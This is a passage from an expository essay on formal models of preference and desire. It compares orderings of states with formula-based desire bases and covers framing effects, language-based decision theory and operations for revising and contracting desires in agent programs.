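The count slightly understates what CP-nets can describe, since they often describe incomplete orderings, but it shows how much the restricted languages leave out. Whether this matters depends on which preferences people have. If most buyers decide by a few features in order of importance, a tree describes their preferences well, and a modeller has little reason to use a more expressive language to cover the other 38,784 rankings.

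Uckelman and Endriss, in *Preference Representation with Weighted Goals*, describe the ideal language as one that covers everything, is as short as possible and makes computation trivial, and they say that demonstrably no such language exists. A program's designer therefore has to decide which preferences to give up or which tasks to leave slow. Some improvements don't require this trade-off. For instance, adding negation to a language of conjunctions with positive or negative weights can make descriptions much shorter, and finding the best state remains NP-complete.

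A program can also translate a customer's preferences in advance into a form that allows quick answers, even if this form is much longer. This suits the programs that interest Fargier and Mengin, which help a customer configure a product and have to respond at once. Fargier and Mengin also propose accepting any set of conditional statements that agrees with some complete tree with at most k atoms per node. This makes some questions quick to answer and guarantees that no two different states tie, but checking whether a set of statements qualifies is hard.

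A list of all the states can represent any ranking, and a program can search it in time proportional to its length, but the list can be too long to use. Uckelman and Endriss discuss auctions in which bidders may bid on any combination of items. They point out that an efficient method for choosing the winner doesn't help the auctioneer much if the bids it has to read are exponentially long. In their later paper, they calculate that a table with a four-byte number for every subset of 32 items takes up 16 gigabytes. Many laptops now have that much memory, but a table for 40 items would take up 4 terabytes.

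So a modeller who starts with an ordering still faces the problem of length. A mathematical model can simply assume a relation ≼ on a million states, but a program has to store it. The program can store a rule that computes which of two states is better instead of the full list, but a rule is also a string of bits. For a typical strict ranking with twenty atoms, the rule would also need about 19.5 million bits.

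## Preferences that depend on how a state is described

An ordering can rank two states that no formula distinguishes. An agent can also have different attitudes to one state depending on how it is described. Suppose Alice likes a street when she hears that nine in ten of last year's buyers still live there, but stops liking it when she hears that one in ten has left. The two sentences are true at the same states. An ordering can't rank the street above itself, and under every definition that derives desires from an ordering, she desires both sentences or neither. A desire base can contain one sentence without the other.

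Even so, the base doesn't make her choices depend on the wording. If we replace a formula in it with an equivalent one, all three rules of comparison generate the same ordering. Storing both formulas matters only under the weights rule, which then counts the same merit twice. To represent choices that depend on wording, a model has to let the agent choose between descriptions.

### The disease problem

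The best-known evidence for such choices comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine a disease that was likely to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read descriptions of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

| Group | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose the certain one |
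|---|---|---|---|
| 152 people | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 72% |
| 155 people | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will | 22% |

Each person saw only one wording, so nobody in the experiment contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, about half the people would have chosen differently given the other wording. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 participants and found the same effect, roughly half as large.

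The two wordings may not describe the same outcomes. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader may take it to mean at least 200. If she also takes "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the certain programme leaves 200 or more survivors in the first version and 200 or fewer in the second. The risky programme saves 200 on average in both. She could then consistently prefer the certain programme in the first version and the risky one in the second.

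This explanation works less well for a medical experiment by McNeil and colleagues, which *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern 2009) uses as its main example. People chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. In one version, they read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years, while for radiation the figures are 100, 77 and 22. The other version gave the corresponding numbers of deaths. In the first version, 18 per cent of people chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent in the second. The figures describe groups of exactly 100 patients, and few readers would take "90 live" to mean "90 or more".

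Other effects of wording may not involve two descriptions of the same state. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments in which the rate of cooperation depends on whether the experimenter calls the game "the community game" or "the Wall Street game", and on whether the options are labelled "I cooperate" and "I cheat" or just A and B. Players may learn from the game's name what other people will expect of them, which is new information about their situation. Some results also vary between experiments. In several, people gave more when the instructions spoke of taking money from the other person instead of giving it, but other experiments did not find this.

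### Goodness as a property of formulas

A semantics for such preferences already existed when Tversky and Kahneman published their results. Van Dalen's "irrational semantics" of 1974, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, has two independent parts. A valuation v makes each formula true or false in the usual way. A measure of goodness m gives each formula a place in a partially ordered set, and these places determine whether one formula is better than another. Because m applies to formulas rather than states, it can give ¬(C ∧ Q) and ¬C ∨ ¬Q different places.

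The name comes mainly from that feature. Van Dalen also considered stricter versions. One requires equivalent formulas to have the same measure, and another requires the set of places to be linearly ordered, so that any two places can be compared. A third uses real numbers as measures and makes the measure of ¬φ the negative of the measure of φ, which gives Rescher's earlier semantics.

Without these conditions, hardly anything follows from what an agent prefers. In the complete logic of the irrational semantics, the only principles about preference are that nothing is better than itself and that "better" is transitive. Alice may put C ∧ Q above C and Q ∧ C below it. We can record such preferences, but we can't use them to predict her attitude to any formula we haven't asked about.

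A dealer could also exploit her, as one could the stamp collector, by charging a penny to exchange a house described as Q ∧ C for the same house described as C ∧ Q, then going back to the first description and starting again. This works only if she doesn't notice that the descriptions are equivalent, or notices and doesn't care. Calling her irrational seems fair if she doesn't care, but harsh if she hasn't noticed, especially when the formulas are long.

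### Games with utilities on descriptions

In *Language-based Games*, players assign utilities to complete descriptions. In the opening example, Bob wants to propose to his girlfriend, but only if it will surprise her. In classical game theory, his utility could depend only on whether he proposes. Here the language also has a formula for "she believes that he will propose", so Bob assigns utilities to four cases.

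| | Bob proposes | Bob doesn't propose |
|---|---|---|
| She believes he will | 0 | 1 |
| She doesn't believe he will | 1 | 0 |

The choice of language affects what game theory predicts. In these games, a Nash equilibrium also requires players to have accurate beliefs about what the others will do. If Bob is sure to propose, his partner believes he will, and he would rather wait. If he is sure not to, she doesn't believe he will, and he would rather propose. If he decides by tossing a coin, she isn't certain he will propose. In this language "believes" means "is certain", so she doesn't believe he will, and he would again rather propose. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

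Earlier work on psychological games would instead use the probability α that she assigns to a proposal, and give Bob a utility of 1 − α if he proposes and α if he doesn't. When α is one half, he is indifferent, so tossing a coin is an equilibrium. The two models differ only in how finely they describe her expectations.

An ordering of states can also represent Bob's preferences, as long as each state includes what his girlfriend believes. So his case shows that states must sometimes include beliefs, not that an agent needs formulas.

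The longer version of *Language-based Games* uses coarse languages to explain some puzzling choices. One puzzle is the Allais paradox, which involves two choices:

- Gamble 1a is a million dollars for certain. Gamble 1b gives an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
- Gamble 2a gives an 11 per cent chance of a million and otherwise nothing. Gamble 2b gives a 10 per cent chance of five million and otherwise nothing.

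Most people choose 1a and 2b. No one who maximises expected utility can strictly prefer both, because each choice depends only on whether 0.11 times the utility of a million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of five million plus 0.01 times the utility of nothing.

Now suppose an agent thinks about chances only in a few words. She treats 89 and 90 per cent as "likely", which she counts as 90 per cent, 10 and 11 per cent as "unlikely", which she counts as 10 per cent, and 1 per cent as "slight", which she counts as 2.5 per cent. Let the utilities of nothing, one million and five million be −10, 1 and 3. With the exact probabilities, 1b is worth 0.89 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 1.09, more than the 1 she gets from 1a. With the approximations, 1b is worth 0.90 + 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.95, so she prefers 1a. In the other choice, the approximations make 2a worth −8.9 and 2b worth −8.7, so she prefers 2b.

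The explanation depends on where one word stops applying and the next begins, and the paper concedes that most of its boundaries look rather arbitrary. The explanation would fail if there were a boundary between 10 and 11 per cent. The paper also distinguishes the language an agent speaks from the language her preferences depend on, which is usually coarser. The second language may even contain descriptions with no English equivalent, as when someone in a blind tasting prefers one ice cream but can't say what she likes about it. On that view, the wine drinker's preference between two clarets has a description, but she couldn't give it to anybody.

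Despite the framework's name, Alice can't prefer one of two equivalent sentences to the other. Every situation that contains one also contains the other, so they can't contribute differently to her utility. A coarse language has the opposite effect, giving different options the same description.

### Choosing between instructions

Leonard Savage's decision theory represents an action as a function from states to outcomes. The modeller supplies the states and outcomes, which may not be the ones the agent has in mind. Blume and colleagues start instead from the wording of the choices offered to the agent. These choices are small programs built from primitive choices, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", and tests, such as "the economy will be strong next year". If t is a test and a and b are choices, then "if t then a else b" is also a choice.

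In the cancer example, Blume and colleagues treat "90 of the 100 live" and "10 of the 100 die" as separate primitive tests. In the survival version, a patient compares "if the survival figures hold, have surgery" with "if the survival figures hold, have radiation". In the mortality version, she compares the same treatments using the mortality figures. No axiom connects the two comparisons, so she can prefer surgery in one and radiation in the other. A more careful patient has a theory, which is a set of tests she takes to be always true. If her theory includes "90 live if and only if 10 die" and the matching statements for the other figures, the axioms imply that she is indifferent between choices that differ only in this wording.

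In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) also use the language to describe the effects of actions. Their primitive actions have the form do(φ), "make φ true". For example, a government might compare raising the minimum wage to $15 with do(true), which amounts to doing nothing. Since φ leaves much of the outcome unspecified, such as whether some businesses will close, a selection function takes a starting state w and the formula φ and picks one state where φ is true. We can read this as the state the agent thinks would result. Robert Stalnaker introduced such functions to interpret sentences of the form "if φ were true, then ψ would be".

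Their representation theorem says that if an agent's preferences over these actions are complete and satisfy four axioms, then there are a finite set of states, a selection function, a probability π and a utility u such that

α is at least as good as β if and only if Σ π(w) · u(α(w)) ≥ Σ π(w) · u(β(w)),

where α(w) is the state that α leads to from w and the sums run over all states. The agent behaves as if she first settled what each vague instruction would bring about and then maximised expected utility.

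The main axiom is cancellation. Take two lists of actions of the same length, and suppose that, whatever the starting state, the actions on both lists call for the same formulas, each the same number of times. If every action on the first list except the last is at least as good as its counterpart on the second, then the last action on the second list must be at least as good as the last on the first. The idea is that the lists are equally good overall, so if the first list is better in the earlier pairs, it must be worse in the last pair.

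Transitivity follows from this. If α is at least as good as β, and β is at least as good as γ, we compare the list α, β, γ with the list β, γ, α. The lists contain the same actions, so α must be at least as good as γ. A similar argument shows that if two actions do the same thing when it rains, what they do then doesn't affect which is better.

The other axioms concern the selection function. One requires that making φ true where it is already true be as good as doing nothing. Another requires that, when φ could come true in several more specific ways and the starting point is fully described, the agent be indifferent between do(φ) and bringing about a particular one of those ways. The last makes the resulting notion of closeness transitive.

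Suppose houses differ only in price and neighbourhood, and Alice has an expensive house in a bad area. If she is indifferent between "make it affordable" and "make it affordable and in a bad area", the construction can treat the affordable house in a bad area as closer to her current one than the affordable house in a good area. If she is indifferent because she doesn't care about the neighbourhood, the two affordable states tie for closeness, and the proof breaks the tie arbitrarily.

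Her preferences between instructions also don't determine how likely she thinks anything is. In the theorem's proof, π can be almost any distribution that gives every starting point a positive probability, because the utilities are then adjusted to compensate.

Everything the agent compares in this framework already has a description. Alice chooses between instructions, not between the states themselves, so she can't state a preference between two houses with the same description. The states in the proof can still differ in a way that no formula expresses. Each state contains a full description of how things are now and another of how they were before the action, but only the first determines which formulas are true. A state in which Alice has just traded an expensive house for an affordable one can therefore satisfy the same formulas as a state in which she had the affordable house all along,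 but have a different utility.

Bjorndahl and Halpern say that their framework lets people respond differently to equivalent policies, such as "every citizen must receive at least $15 an hour" and "every employer must pay at least $15 an hour". This works if the two policies are separate atoms, but not if they are formulas that are equivalent by logic alone. If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, ψ counts as the only "more specific" way of making φ true, so the second axiom on selection makes the agent indifferent between do(φ) and do(ψ) from every starting point. Cancellation then extends this indifference to the choice as a whole.

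In *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, a later version for sequences of actions, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023) prove a representation theorem for complete and transitive preferences using only a form of cancellation. They note that this axiom prevents agents from distinguishing logically equivalent formulas. They also call it "not particularly intuitive" and hope to replace it with simpler axioms.

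### Descriptions that fit many things

Most descriptions that people choose between leave some details open. Piermont and Pivato (2024), in *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences*, give the example of someone who prefers "a banana" to "an apple" but would take a crisp Gala apple over an over-ripe, dented banana. They study a cautious agent who finds description *a* at least as good as description *b* if, for every outcome that fits *a*, some outcome that fits *b* is no better than it.

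This is the pessimistic rule from Lorini's logic. Under Alice's ranking, she prefers "well built" to "in a good neighbourhood", because the worst well-built house (s6) ranks above the worst house in a good neighbourhood (s7). What is new is the direction of the argument. Lorini starts with a ranking of states, whereas Piermont and Pivato start with a complete and transitive ranking of descriptions. They prove that it comes from some ranking of outcomes by the cautious rule exactly when it satisfies two axioms:

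- A more specific description is always at least as good as a less specific one.
- If a and a′ are each strictly better than b, then "a or a′" is strictly better than b.

An outcome need not have a description that fits it alone, since one can keep adding details to a description of an apple without ever singling out one apple. In the main construction, an outcome is a consistent, possibly infinite collection of descriptions. It contains everything that follows from its members, and it contains at least one of a and b whenever it contains "a or b". The ranking of descriptions determines the ranking of outcomes, with outcome x at least as good as outcome y if, for every description of y, some description of x is at least as good. Two outcomes that fit the same descriptions therefore tie, as they do under a desire base.

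Piermont and Pivato have in mind settings such as a contract that the other party will read as unfavourably as possible. Outside such settings, the first axiom has strange consequences. It implies that "a house with a collapsed roof" is at least as good as "a house", because the first description is more specific. This makes sense if someone hostile will choose the house. If Alice will choose it herself, she should judge each description by the best house that fits it, and reversing the axioms gives a theorem for this case.

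When two descriptions are equivalent, each is at least as specific as the other, so the cautious agent is indifferent between them and wording alone cannot sway her.

### Finer states and impossible states

Someone who prefers to start with an ordering can reply that the states are too coarse. Savage defined a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". If the wording affects what people choose, it is relevant, and each state should include it. Alice's eight kinds of house, each described in two ways, then give sixteen states, which an ordinary ordering can rank.

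Splitting states by how they are described is sometimes right. A player who avoids the option called "I cheat" may care about not being a cheat, and a model that omits this omits part of what she wants. Splitting is less convincing for the cancer patient, who wants to live and whose chances are the same in both leaflets. If we split the states by leaflet and rank them differently, we represent her as caring about which leaflet she reads.

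The reply also needs a limit, because one could split the stamp collector's states in the same way, so that having stamp A after turning down B differs from having stamp A after turning down C. Her cycle would disappear, and so would the argument that she is making a mistake. To split a state, we need a reason to think the agent cares about the difference, beyond the fact that her choices would otherwise look inconsistent.

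The alternative is to keep the formulas and admit impossible states. Blume and colleagues allow interpretations under which a test and its negation are both true at a state, or neither is. If ¬(C ∧ Q) can be true and ¬C ∨ ¬Q false at the same state, the two formulas are no longer true at the same set of states, and an agent can desire one without the other. Such a state can represent what someone imagines before she has worked out the logic.

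With enough impossible states, an ordering can reproduce any desire base exactly. We add a state at which the formulas in the base are true and all other formulas are false, and rank it above every other state. The agent then has a best-state desire for φ exactly when φ is in her base, even if the base contains both C and ¬C. But an ordering built this way does little more than restate the list of formulas.

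Allowing impossible states also gives up much of what made possible states useful. In Alice's model, the truth values of three atoms determine those of every other formula, so there are only eight states. If twenty formulas can each be true or false independently, there are 1,048,576 states. We also can't infer that C is true at a state because C ∧ Q is true there, unless we restrict which impossible states we allow.

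Conversely, a desire base can copy an ordering if we add new atoms or names. Like names, labels for wordings don't help us predict preferences about anything new. We can predict how the cancer patient will respond to a leaflet she hasn't read if we know that she recoils from any mention of death, but not if we know only that she ranks the state with one leaflet above the state with the other.

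## Changing desires by editing formulas or by reordering states

Alice's desires have stayed the same so far. Now suppose she cares only about price and quality, in that order, until a burglary at a friend's flat makes her want a good neighbourhood too. A modeller who stores her desires as formulas adds N to the list, while one who stores them as a ranking of states reorders the states. The two methods can be made to produce exactly the same ranking when Alice gains a desire, but they can produce different ones when she gives one up.

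### Adding a desire

Let C ≫ Q be the priority base in which C is more important than Q. It ranks s1 and s2 highest, then s3 and s4, then s5 and s6, then s7 and s8, with a tie in each pair. The modeller can add N at the top (N ≫ C ≫ Q), at the bottom (C ≫ Q ≫ N), or alongside C and Q, where N is neither more nor less important than either.

Two operations change an ordering directly:

- Radical upgrade by φ puts every φ-state strictly above every ¬φ-state and keeps the old order within each group.
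- Suggestion of φ removes u ≼ v whenever φ is true at u and false at v, and changes nothing else. Van Benthem and Liu introduced it in 2007 to model the effect of a public suggestion.

The table shows what happens to some pairs of houses.

| Houses | Before (C ≫ Q) | N at the top, or radical upgrade | N alongside, or suggestion | N at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 and s2 | tie | s1 better | s1 better | s1 better |
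| s2 and s3 | s2 better | s3 better | incomparable | s2 better |
| s2 and s7 | s2 better | s7 better | incomparable | s2 better |
| s3 and s6 | s3 better | s3 better | s3 better | s3 better |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents both matches as general facts, and the priority rule explains them. Suppose φ is at the top. If u and v agree on φ, it makes no difference to how they compare. If only v satisfies φ, gaining φ makes up for every loss, so v is better. If φ is alongside, gaining it makes up for nothing, and nothing makes up for losing it. So u ≼ v survives exactly when it held before and the move from u to v doesn't lose φ. (Adding φ at the bottom only breaks ties.)

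Radical upgrades and suggestions suit different kinds of influence. After a radical upgrade, Alice would take the house in s7, whose only merit is its neighbourhood, over an affordable, well-built house in a bad area. A suggestion leaves her unable to choose between them. If she had originally preferred bad neighbourhoods, a suggestion of N would leave her torn, just as the base {N, ¬N} does under the subset rule.

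The order of upgrades also matters. If Alice starts out indifferent between all houses, upgrades by N, then Q, then C produce the ranking for C ≫ Q ≫ N, because the latest desire always takes priority. Suggesting the same three formulas in any order produces the subset ordering for {C, Q, N}.

Both operations can be written as small programs for moving between states. A program can test a formula, follow a link to a state at least as good, or jump to any state, and it can combine these steps with "then" and "or". After a suggestion of φ, the links are those that start at a ¬φ-state or end at a φ-state. One can therefore work out the effects of a change before making it. For example, let ψ be a formula built from atoms. After a radical upgrade by N, some state at least as good as the current one satisfies ψ if and only if the following formula is true now:

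(N ∧ ⟨≼⟩(N ∧ ψ)) ∨ (¬N ∧ (⟨≼⟩(¬N ∧ ψ) ∨ E(N ∧ ψ)))

From a house in a good neighbourhood, the upgrade keeps only the links to good neighbourhoods. From any other house, it keeps the links to bad neighbourhoods and adds links to all the good ones. Lorini gives a full set of such rewriting rules for his logic, so the operators for change add nothing that couldn't already be stated in the original language.

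Neither operation affects a preference between two indistinguishable states, such as Alice's preference for the house with the lighter kitchen, because φ is true at both states or at neither.

### Giving up a desire

Alice has the base C ≫ Q. Bob, another buyer, likes a bargain, meaning a house that is both affordable and well built, so he has the base C ∧ Q ≫ C ≫ Q. They rank houses identically: first those that are affordable and well built, then those that are only affordable, then those that are only well built, and last those that are neither.

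Alice and Bob now both inherit money and stop wanting a low price for its own sake, so the modeller deletes C from each base. Alice is left with Q, so she ranks all well-built houses equally. Bob is left with C ∧ Q ≫ Q, so he still prefers an affordable well-built house to an unaffordable one.

No operation on orderings can reproduce this, because it would have to turn one ordering into two different ones when given the same formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Fenrong Liu with the result that deletion is not definable by the relation-changing programs described above. The example of Alice and Bob shows that a richer programming language wouldn't help. The same argument applies to "top deletion", which removes whatever is most important and would leave Alice with Q and Bob with C ≫ Q.

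The difficulty arises even when formulas aren't ranked by importance. Under the subset rule, {C, Q} and {C, Q, C ∧ Q} generate the same ordering, but they generate different orderings once C is removed from both. Requiring equivalent formulas to be removed together would solve the problem if Bob's base contained both C and ¬¬C, but it doesn't help here, because C ∧ Q is not equivalent to C.

Someone who starts with orderings can reply that giving up a desire should be defined as a change to the ordering, without reference to a base. One of several candidates is natural contraction, an operation in *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* that takes the best states where the formula is false and raises them to the top. If Alice has the ranking from s8 up to s1 and contracts by C, s5 joins s1 at the top and nothing else moves. She no longer has a best-state desire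 for a low price, but she still prefers s2 to s6, which differ only in price.

Lexicographic contraction, which Souza and colleagues use, goes further. It divides the states into those where the formula is true and those where it is false, then ranks the best states of each group equally, the second best equally, and so on. Alice's s1 then ranks equally with s5, s2 with s6, s3 with s7, and s4 with s8. Q ≫ N generates this same ordering, so here the result is the same as deleting C.

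Souza and colleagues also describe a matching edit for bases whose formulas are all conjunctions of atoms and negated atoms. The edit replaces each occurrence of the unwanted atom or its negation with ⊤, instead of deleting whole formulas. This turns Bob's base into Q ≫ ⊤ ≫ Q, which ranks houses by quality alone, so he and Alice end up ranking houses the same way.

This edit does not always have the same effect as lexicographic contraction, although they claim it does. Suppose a buyer's only desire is C ∧ Q, that the house be affordable and well built. Among affordable houses, the well-built ones come first and the others second. Expensive houses all tie for first in their group. Lexicographic contraction then lines up the two groups, which ranks an expensive, badly built house above an affordable, badly built one. The edit produces the base {Q}, under which these two houses tie. The edit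 gives the more sensible result, since a buyer who has merely stopped caring about price has no reason to prefer the expensive house.

Finding an edit that matches a reordering is easier than the reverse. If every ordering has a base, the modeller can match any reordering by replacing the old base with one for the new ordering. But the two bases may have no formula in common, and then we can't tell from the edit which desire the agent gave up.

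### Radical and conservative revision

A new desire needn't override everything else. Lorini distinguishes radical desire revision, which applies radical upgrade to the states an agent can't rule out, from a conservative kind that changes much less.

After a radical revision with a formula φ built from atoms, an agent both desires and strongly desires φ in Lorini's senses, provided she didn't already know that φ was true. In his example, the first of the two vehicles at the crossroads learns that the second is an ambulance and revises its desires with "the second vehicle loses no time". Its best outcome is now to stop while the ambulance continues, followed by continuing while the ambulance stops, then both stopping, and last a collision. The first vehicle still desires not to lose time, since the collision remains the worst outcome, but it no longer strongly desires this.

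Conservative revision with φ moves only the least desirable ¬φ-states, and puts them at the bottom. Suppose Alice has the same ranking as before and decides she wants a house beyond her budget, to impress her brother. The table lists the houses from best to worst after each kind of revision with ¬C.

| Revision | Alice's new ranking |
|---|---|
| none | s1, s2, s3, s4, s5, s6, s7, s8 |
| radical | s5, s6, s7, s8, s1, s2, s3, s4 |
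| conservative | s1, s2, s3, s5, s6, s7, s8, s4 |

After the conservative revision, her worst house is affordable, so in Lorini's weaker sense she desires ¬C and no longer desires C. But her three favourite houses are still affordable, so it would be misleading to tell an estate agent that she now wants something expensive.

This revision also corresponds to adding a formula at the top, but that formula is C → (Q ∨ N) rather than ¬C. It is false only at s4. The modeller has to work out from the old ranking which formula to add, and the resulting base doesn't contain the desire that prompted the change.

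The natural aim of changing as little as possible doesn't always determine which change to make. Sven Ove Hansson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, points out that one can accept a new preference for φ over ψ by moving either of them. Suppose Alice ranks s4 first, s5 second and s6 third, and must come to prefer s6 to s4. She could raise s6 above s4, which gives the order s6, s4, s5, or lower s4 below s6, which gives s5, s6, s4. Each change reverses two comparisons, but the resulting orders rank s4 and s5 differently.

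### Desires with strengths

In *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*, Dubois, Lorini and Prade give each stored desire a strength between 0 and 1. A state's appeal is the strength of the strongest desire it satisfies. An agent's desire for φ is as strong as the appeal of the least appealing state where φ is true, so wanting "tea or coffee" means finding both satisfactory.

On this view, desires conflict when together they give every state some appeal. The agent would then desire ⊤, and therefore every formula. Dubois and colleagues call the lowest appeal of any state the level of unacceptability, and they require it to be 0. To add a desire, one computes this level with the new desire included, then discards every old desire whose strength is at or below it.

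Suppose Alice desires C with strength 0.8 and N with strength 0.4, and then acquires a desire for ¬C with strength 1. Every affordable house has an appeal of 0.8 and every other house an appeal of 1, so the level is 0.8. She loses C, as one would expect, but she also loses N, which had nothing to do with the conflict. If the strengths of C and N were swapped, the level would be 0.4 and she would keep N. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge this effect and say the weaker desires are "drowned".

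The rule also requires the new desire to be strong enough. If Alice desires C with strength 0.8 and adds ¬C with strength 0.3, the level is 0.3, so both desires remain and still conflict.

Giving up a desire is again harder than adding one. Dubois and colleagues define contraction on the appeal of states. To stop desiring φ, the agent reduces the appeal of the least appealing φ-states to 0. Suppose Alice desires an affordable house (C) with strength 0.8 and a house in a good neighbourhood (N) with strength 0.4. All affordable houses have an appeal of 0.8, so contraction by C reduces them all to 0, including those in good neighbourhoods. An expensive house in a good neighbourhood keeps its appeal of 0.4. Deleting C from her list would instead leave every house in a good neighbourhood at 0.4. The results differ because a state's appeal depends only on the strongest desire it satisfies, so we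 can't recover a weaker desire from that number after the strongest one is removed.

### Old fish

A person can change what they want to do without changing their desires. Jérôme Lang and Leendert van der Torre describe a person who wants to eat the sushi on a plate, learns that the cook made it with old fish, and then wants not to eat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a preference that changes because a belief does. In a similar case from Dubois and colleagues, however, the diner keeps her taste for sushi, which they count as her desire, and changes only her intention to eat it in that restaurant.

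The two descriptions are compatible if we rank complete states. Suppose the diner likes fresh sushi best, then no sushi, and old sushi least. At first she thinks the fish is fresh, so eating it is the best outcome she considers likely. When she learns that it is old, she compares eating old sushi with eating none. Her ranking of states stays the same, but her preference between eating and not eating, which Lorini calls a realistic preference, reverses.

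If she is offered a fresh plate and eats from it, only her beliefs changed. If she refuses it because she no longer likes sushi, her ranking changed as well. The distinction is less clear in the construction that stores desires as beliefs about rewards, because every change of desire there is also a change of belief.

Lang and van der Torre propose eight postulates for preferences that respond to news. One requires an agent who learns something she already expected to keep her preferences. This fits the diner, who didn't expect old fish, but small chances are a problem for it. Someone with a lottery ticket expects to lose but still prefers keeping the ticket to throwing it away. When she learns that it has lost, as she expected, she no longer minds throwing it away. Another postulate requires an agent to keep a desire after learning that it has come true, so a person who wanted to be rich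 still wants to be rich after learning that she is. The encyclopedia notes that this is debatable, since in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory the desire may lapse.

### Reading a program as a preference model

These correspondences matter in practice because a program can edit a short list of formulas much faster than it can reorder a million states. In the agent programs of Souza and colleagues, K is the set of formulas the program knows, and B and D are its ranked beliefs and desires. Each plan it has adopted has a precondition and a result. The translation into a model has three steps:

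1. The states are all the assignments of truth values to atoms that make every formula in K true.
2. B generates an ordering of the states by plausibility, and D generates one by desirability.
3. The set of plans stays the same.

The translation back relies on their Proposition 16, with the limits noted earlier.

One can then find the agent's desires from either the program or the model. In the program, one goes down D from the most important level, keeping each level that is consistent with those already kept. The agent desires whatever follows from the formulas kept. In the model, its desires are its best-state desires.

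Suppose Alice's program knows that no affordable house is in a good neighbourhood, and its desires are C, N and Q in that order. The program keeps C, skips N and keeps Q. Its knowledge rules out s1 and s3, which leaves six states in the model. The best is s2, an affordable, well-built house in a bad neighbourhood. Both methods find that the program desires C and Q, but also that it desires a bad neighbourhood, which is the usual drawback of defining desires as whatever holds in the best states.

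Souza and colleagues state that the two methods agree for every coherent program. A program is coherent if it meets these conditions:

- Its knowledge is consistent, and the formulas it knows are exactly those at level 0 of B and of D.
- The result of each adopted plan implies some desire that the program keeps.
- The program believes that each plan's precondition is true and doesn't already believe that its result is.
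- The results of all the plans are consistent with one another.

A model is coherent if the agent believes each plan's precondition, and each plan's result is possible, not already believed, and true at all the most desirable states. According to Proposition 16, a program is coherent exactly when its model is, but the dentist's patient is a counterexample. Suppose her program wants a filling first and no pain second, and has adopted a plan to see the dentist, whose result is "filling and pain". This result implies the desire for a filling, which the program keeps, so the program can be coherent. But she has no pain in the most desirable states, so the plan's result is false there and the model is not coherent. The condition on programs is better, since a sensible plan can have a side effect that the agent doesn't want.

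The translation is most useful for reasoning about change. To revise its desires with φ, a program puts φ at level 1, below only what it knows, and moves its other desires down. This has the same effect as a radical upgrade of the model. If φ is consistent with what the program knows, the most desirable states after the upgrade are φ-states. A programmer can therefore be sure, without listing any states, that the edited program desires φ.

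Using the list can be slow, because finding which levels to keep requires one consistency check per level, and such checks are NP-complete in general. If every stored formula is a conjunction of atoms and negated atoms, Souza and colleagues show that a program can find the levels in polynomial time. It can then easily check whether it desires a given conjunction of this kind. Souza and colleagues say that it can also quickly check any disjunction of such conjunctions, but this goes too far. A program that stores no knowledge or desires counts as desiring exactly the formulas that are always true, and no fast method is known for recognising these among such disjunctions.

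A designer can also specify a rule for the model and translate it into edits to the program. *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* gives the example of an agent that drops any intention to bring about ¬φ when it comes to believe φ. The designer combines a contraction of the agent's desires by ¬φ with an upgrade of its beliefs by φ, and both have counterparts in priority graphs. The method is sound, but the rule is doubtful because it suits only facts that the agent can't change. For example, a heating system that comes to believe that the room is cold should not drop its intention to make the room warm.

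### Refining goals and keeping the ones that must wait

Other designs combine an ordering with a list of goals. In AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents, a program normally chooses how to achieve a goal but not which version of the goal to pursue. *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2022) lets a program adopt a goal with some details left open, such as "book a flight", and fill them in when it needs to act. The program chooses the details using an extended form of CP-net, so a designer can change what the agent prefers by editing the stated preferences, without changing its plans.

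In *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (2010), Khan and Lespérance let an agent have conflicting goals, each with its own priority. The agent chooses which goals to pursue by going through them in order of priority and skipping any that are incompatible with more important ones, much as the programs above select their desires. It keeps the goals it skips. For example, Alice's agent might set aside her wish for a good neighbourhood because every affordable house is in a bad one. If a cheap house in a good street then comes on the market, the agent can take up the wish again without asking her.
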